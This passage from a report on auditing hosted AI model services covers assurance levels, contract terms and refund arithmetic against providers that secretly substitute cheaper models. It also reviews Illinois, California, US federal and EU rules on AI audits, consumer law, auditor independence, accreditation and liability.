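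| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels measure confidence in a company's safety and security claims, so they don't correspond exactly to the four assurances above. A developer could pass an AAL-2 audit in March and misroute requests in August. Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring of API behaviour and configuration changes between the deeper audits, and output tests could be part of this. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, so they have some interest in more auditing, but their proposal to let findings expire would help customers regardless of who did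 the audits.

### Contract terms

An assurance is more useful if the customer can act on it when it fails. These terms would cover most of what an audit needs:

| Subject | What the contract should state | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact revision, the precision of weights and cache, the chat template, and any permitted fallback model | The provider changes the service but keeps the name |
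| Changes | 30 days' notice of planned changes, and notice within a day of emergency ones | The auditor compares answers with an outdated reference |
| Seeds | The customer may set the sampling seed, and the provider documents its sampler | The auditor can replay only answers at temperature zero |
| Records | The provider signs each answer and reports which model produced it | The provider disputes the customer's log |
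| Testing | The customer or its auditor may test without warning, and may publish after giving the provider two weeks to reply | The provider closes the auditor's account or threatens to sue |
| Remedies | Refunds for the affected share of traffic, and a right to leave without penalty | The customer proves a breach and gets nothing |

The 30 days and two weeks are only suggestions. A provider repairing a security hole can't wait a month, and a customer running a medical application might need longer to retest it.

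Refunds need some care. Suppose a request costs one cent and the provider saves half a cent by sending it to a cheaper model. An auditor checks one request in 1,000 and recognises the cheaper model 90% of the time. If the provider has to refund only the requests that the auditor catches, each substituted request costs it an average of

0.001 × 0.9 × 1 cent = 0.0009 cents

That hardly deters a provider that saves half a cent by substituting. If the contract instead applies the sample's result to the whole bill, the provider refunds 2% of the fees when an audit finds substitution in 2% of the sample. The expected refund is then 0.9 cents per substituted request, so the provider loses money by cheating. Cheating would be profitable again if the auditor recognised fewer than half of the substitutions, so the contract should require a refund of several times the fee for changes that are hard to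 detect.

Customers should get the refund whenever the service diverges from the specification, even if the provider was honest, since they lose just as much when a bug makes the answers worse. In return, providers will reasonably want protection from false alarms. The contract could let them demand a second test on a local copy of the model, once both sides have agreed on the specification.

Some providers already publicly make some of these promises, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for fallback models. But a promise on a help page may not be part of the contract, because business agreements often exclude statements made elsewhere. Standard terms for online services also commonly disclaim warranties, limit damages to recent fees and let the supplier change the service. A customer should check for those clauses before relying on a precise specification.

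Small customers rarely get to negotiate unless a routing platform does it for them. Governments buy enough to set their own conditions, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in procurement, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence.

### What the new AI laws reach

Most of the new rules for advanced AI concern developers' safety practices. A regulator may learn a lot about how a company evaluated a model without learning whether customers are getting that model.

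Illinois is the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, applies this duty to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

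The auditor, who gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, checks whether the company complies with these duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so customers can read at least part of the report.

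The act's rule on new versions comes closest to covering the served model. Before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, a large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments. But the developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial, so one that began serving a 4-bit copy could decide that the change was too small to report. The developer also doesn't have to identify in the required report the exact weights or precision that the evaluators tested. A small amendment requiring those two items would give anyone auditing the service a definite build to compare with.

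A host that only runs other companies' models is outside these duties, because the act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model. For developers it covers, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and the act gives customers no right to sue. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York's RAISE Act doesn't give them that right either. But the Illinois act leaves existing rights intact, so customers can still enforce their contracts.

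California has chosen to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed two bills to this effect in September 2026. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether these auditors can assess a model "in operation", which could include the model as customers receive it.

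The companion law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The law defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An academic who sends questions to an endpoint and compares the answers with a reference is probably not conducting a covered audit. A firm hired by a host to review its routing controls might be, if some California law required those controls. Auditors who do both kinds of work should get legal advice before 2029.

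The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee.

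The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the stated aim of ensuring that the companies' technology "behaves as intended". The controls apply during deployment as well as training, so an auditor who interpreted that broadly could ask whether the deployed model is the one the company tested, but none of the accord's four commitments requires this. The external auditor assesses the controls and the board committee receives the reports, so customers learn the result only if the company chooses to publish it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so two companies could both claim compliance after very different audits.

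Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

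Testing through the ordinary public API would let the Commission examine what customers actually receive. But the duties this power enforces concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk. A mismatch would matter mainly as evidence that the developer had breached one of those duties, for instance by having assessed a different version from the one it released. Under the Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market, so a host that rents out an unmodified open-weight model would generally fall outside the Commission's evaluation.

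### Consumer law and misdescribed services

Older laws against misleading descriptions are a better fit for a host that advertises one model and runs another. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Commission asks whether a claim would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. It doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, so it could use evidence from output tests, which can't show intent. It would still have to show that the difference mattered. Selling a cheaper model under a famous name would be a strong case, but selling an 8-bit copy of the advertised model that performs almost identically might not be.

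Customers can't sue under section 5 themselves, though many states have similar laws that allow private claims. In the EU, Directive 2019/770 requires a digital service to match its description in the contract. If it doesn't, the consumer can demand a repair and, if that fails, a lower price or an end to the contract.

The directive also requires the trader to prove that the service conformed to the contract if a fault becomes apparent during a subscription. A subscriber with a credible audit report wouldn't have to reconstruct what happened on the provider's servers, and a provider with attestation or signed records could defend itself much more easily. But the directive protects only consumers, so the businesses that buy most API access have to rely on their contracts and the general law on misrepresentation.

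These laws require a service to match its description, so they cover the *evaluated* model only if the description mentions it. A host that advertises "Model X" has promised only that model. If it adds "as tested in the developer's safety report", it has also promised the tested version, and it could breach that promise by secretly serving a compressed copy, even if the copy's ordinary answers were just as good. Customers who care about safety therefore have reason to ask for that wording.

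### Independent auditors

Illinois lets the company under audit choose and pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. California allows reasonable pay on similar terms. These rules stop the crudest forms of influence, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

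They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. California adopted a waiting period only for people leaving companies. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit may not help to audit it for 12 months after leaving the company. An early draft of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start work there as soon as it ends.

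Auditors' freedom to publish also matters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, summarises rules that Anthropic proposed in June. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. That is more generous than AB 1405, which requires auditors to give their report to the audited company but not to the public. The report must still list material gaps in the auditor's access and anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. A customer should ask the provider for that list along with the conclusion.

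### Accreditation

Customers will not be able to use California's registry to tell which auditors are good. Auditors register by paying a fee and describing their services, qualifications and methods, and the state must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their own profession's standards, which cover independence and evidence well but do not cover chat templates or sampling seeds. The designation under SB 813 will probably be more selective, though that depends on the criteria the agency adopts.

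Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with several tiers and specialties. A body with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation would oversee the programme. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets.

Accrediting people to check hosted models should be easier than accrediting them to judge a company's safety culture, because an examiner can build test services and know which model each one runs. Suppose a candidate tests 50 honest endpoints, mixed with others that secretly run a substitute model, and may wrongly flag at most one honest endpoint. A candidate who wrongly flags 1% of honest endpoints on average would meet that limit 91% of the time, while one who wrongly flags 10% would meet it only about 3% of the time. The examiner could set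 a similar limit for missed substitutions, and change the models every year so that candidates can't learn the answers.

### Liability when an audit is wrong

California considered letting a good audit protect a company in court. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved organisation had certified the model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the AI caused harm.

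The final wording is better for customers. Under the early wording, a developer might have used a certificate for the full-precision model to defend itself after a compressed copy caused harm, and the injured person would have had to argue about whether the two were the same model. A court can now weigh the certificate along with evidence of what the service was running when the harm occurred.

Auditors can cause losses too. A false accusation may drive customers away from an honest host, and a false pass may lead customers to rely on a bad service. Customers who read a published pass usually have no contract with the auditor, so they may find it hard to recover their losses. Auditors should therefore state who may rely on an assurance and how much they will pay if their carelessness made it wrong. An auditor who accepts no liability is offering an opinion, which may still be useful but should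 cost less.

Unlimited liability would have the opposite problem, since few universities or small firms would risk naming a host. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, with careless auditors still liable for the damage they cause. A safe harbour for tests of hosted models could reasonably require the auditor to fix the rules in advance, run an honest control, keep the answers and give the provider a chance to reply. An auditor who met these conditions but still made an honest mistake would have to correct it promptly, but would not have to compensate the host for lost sales.
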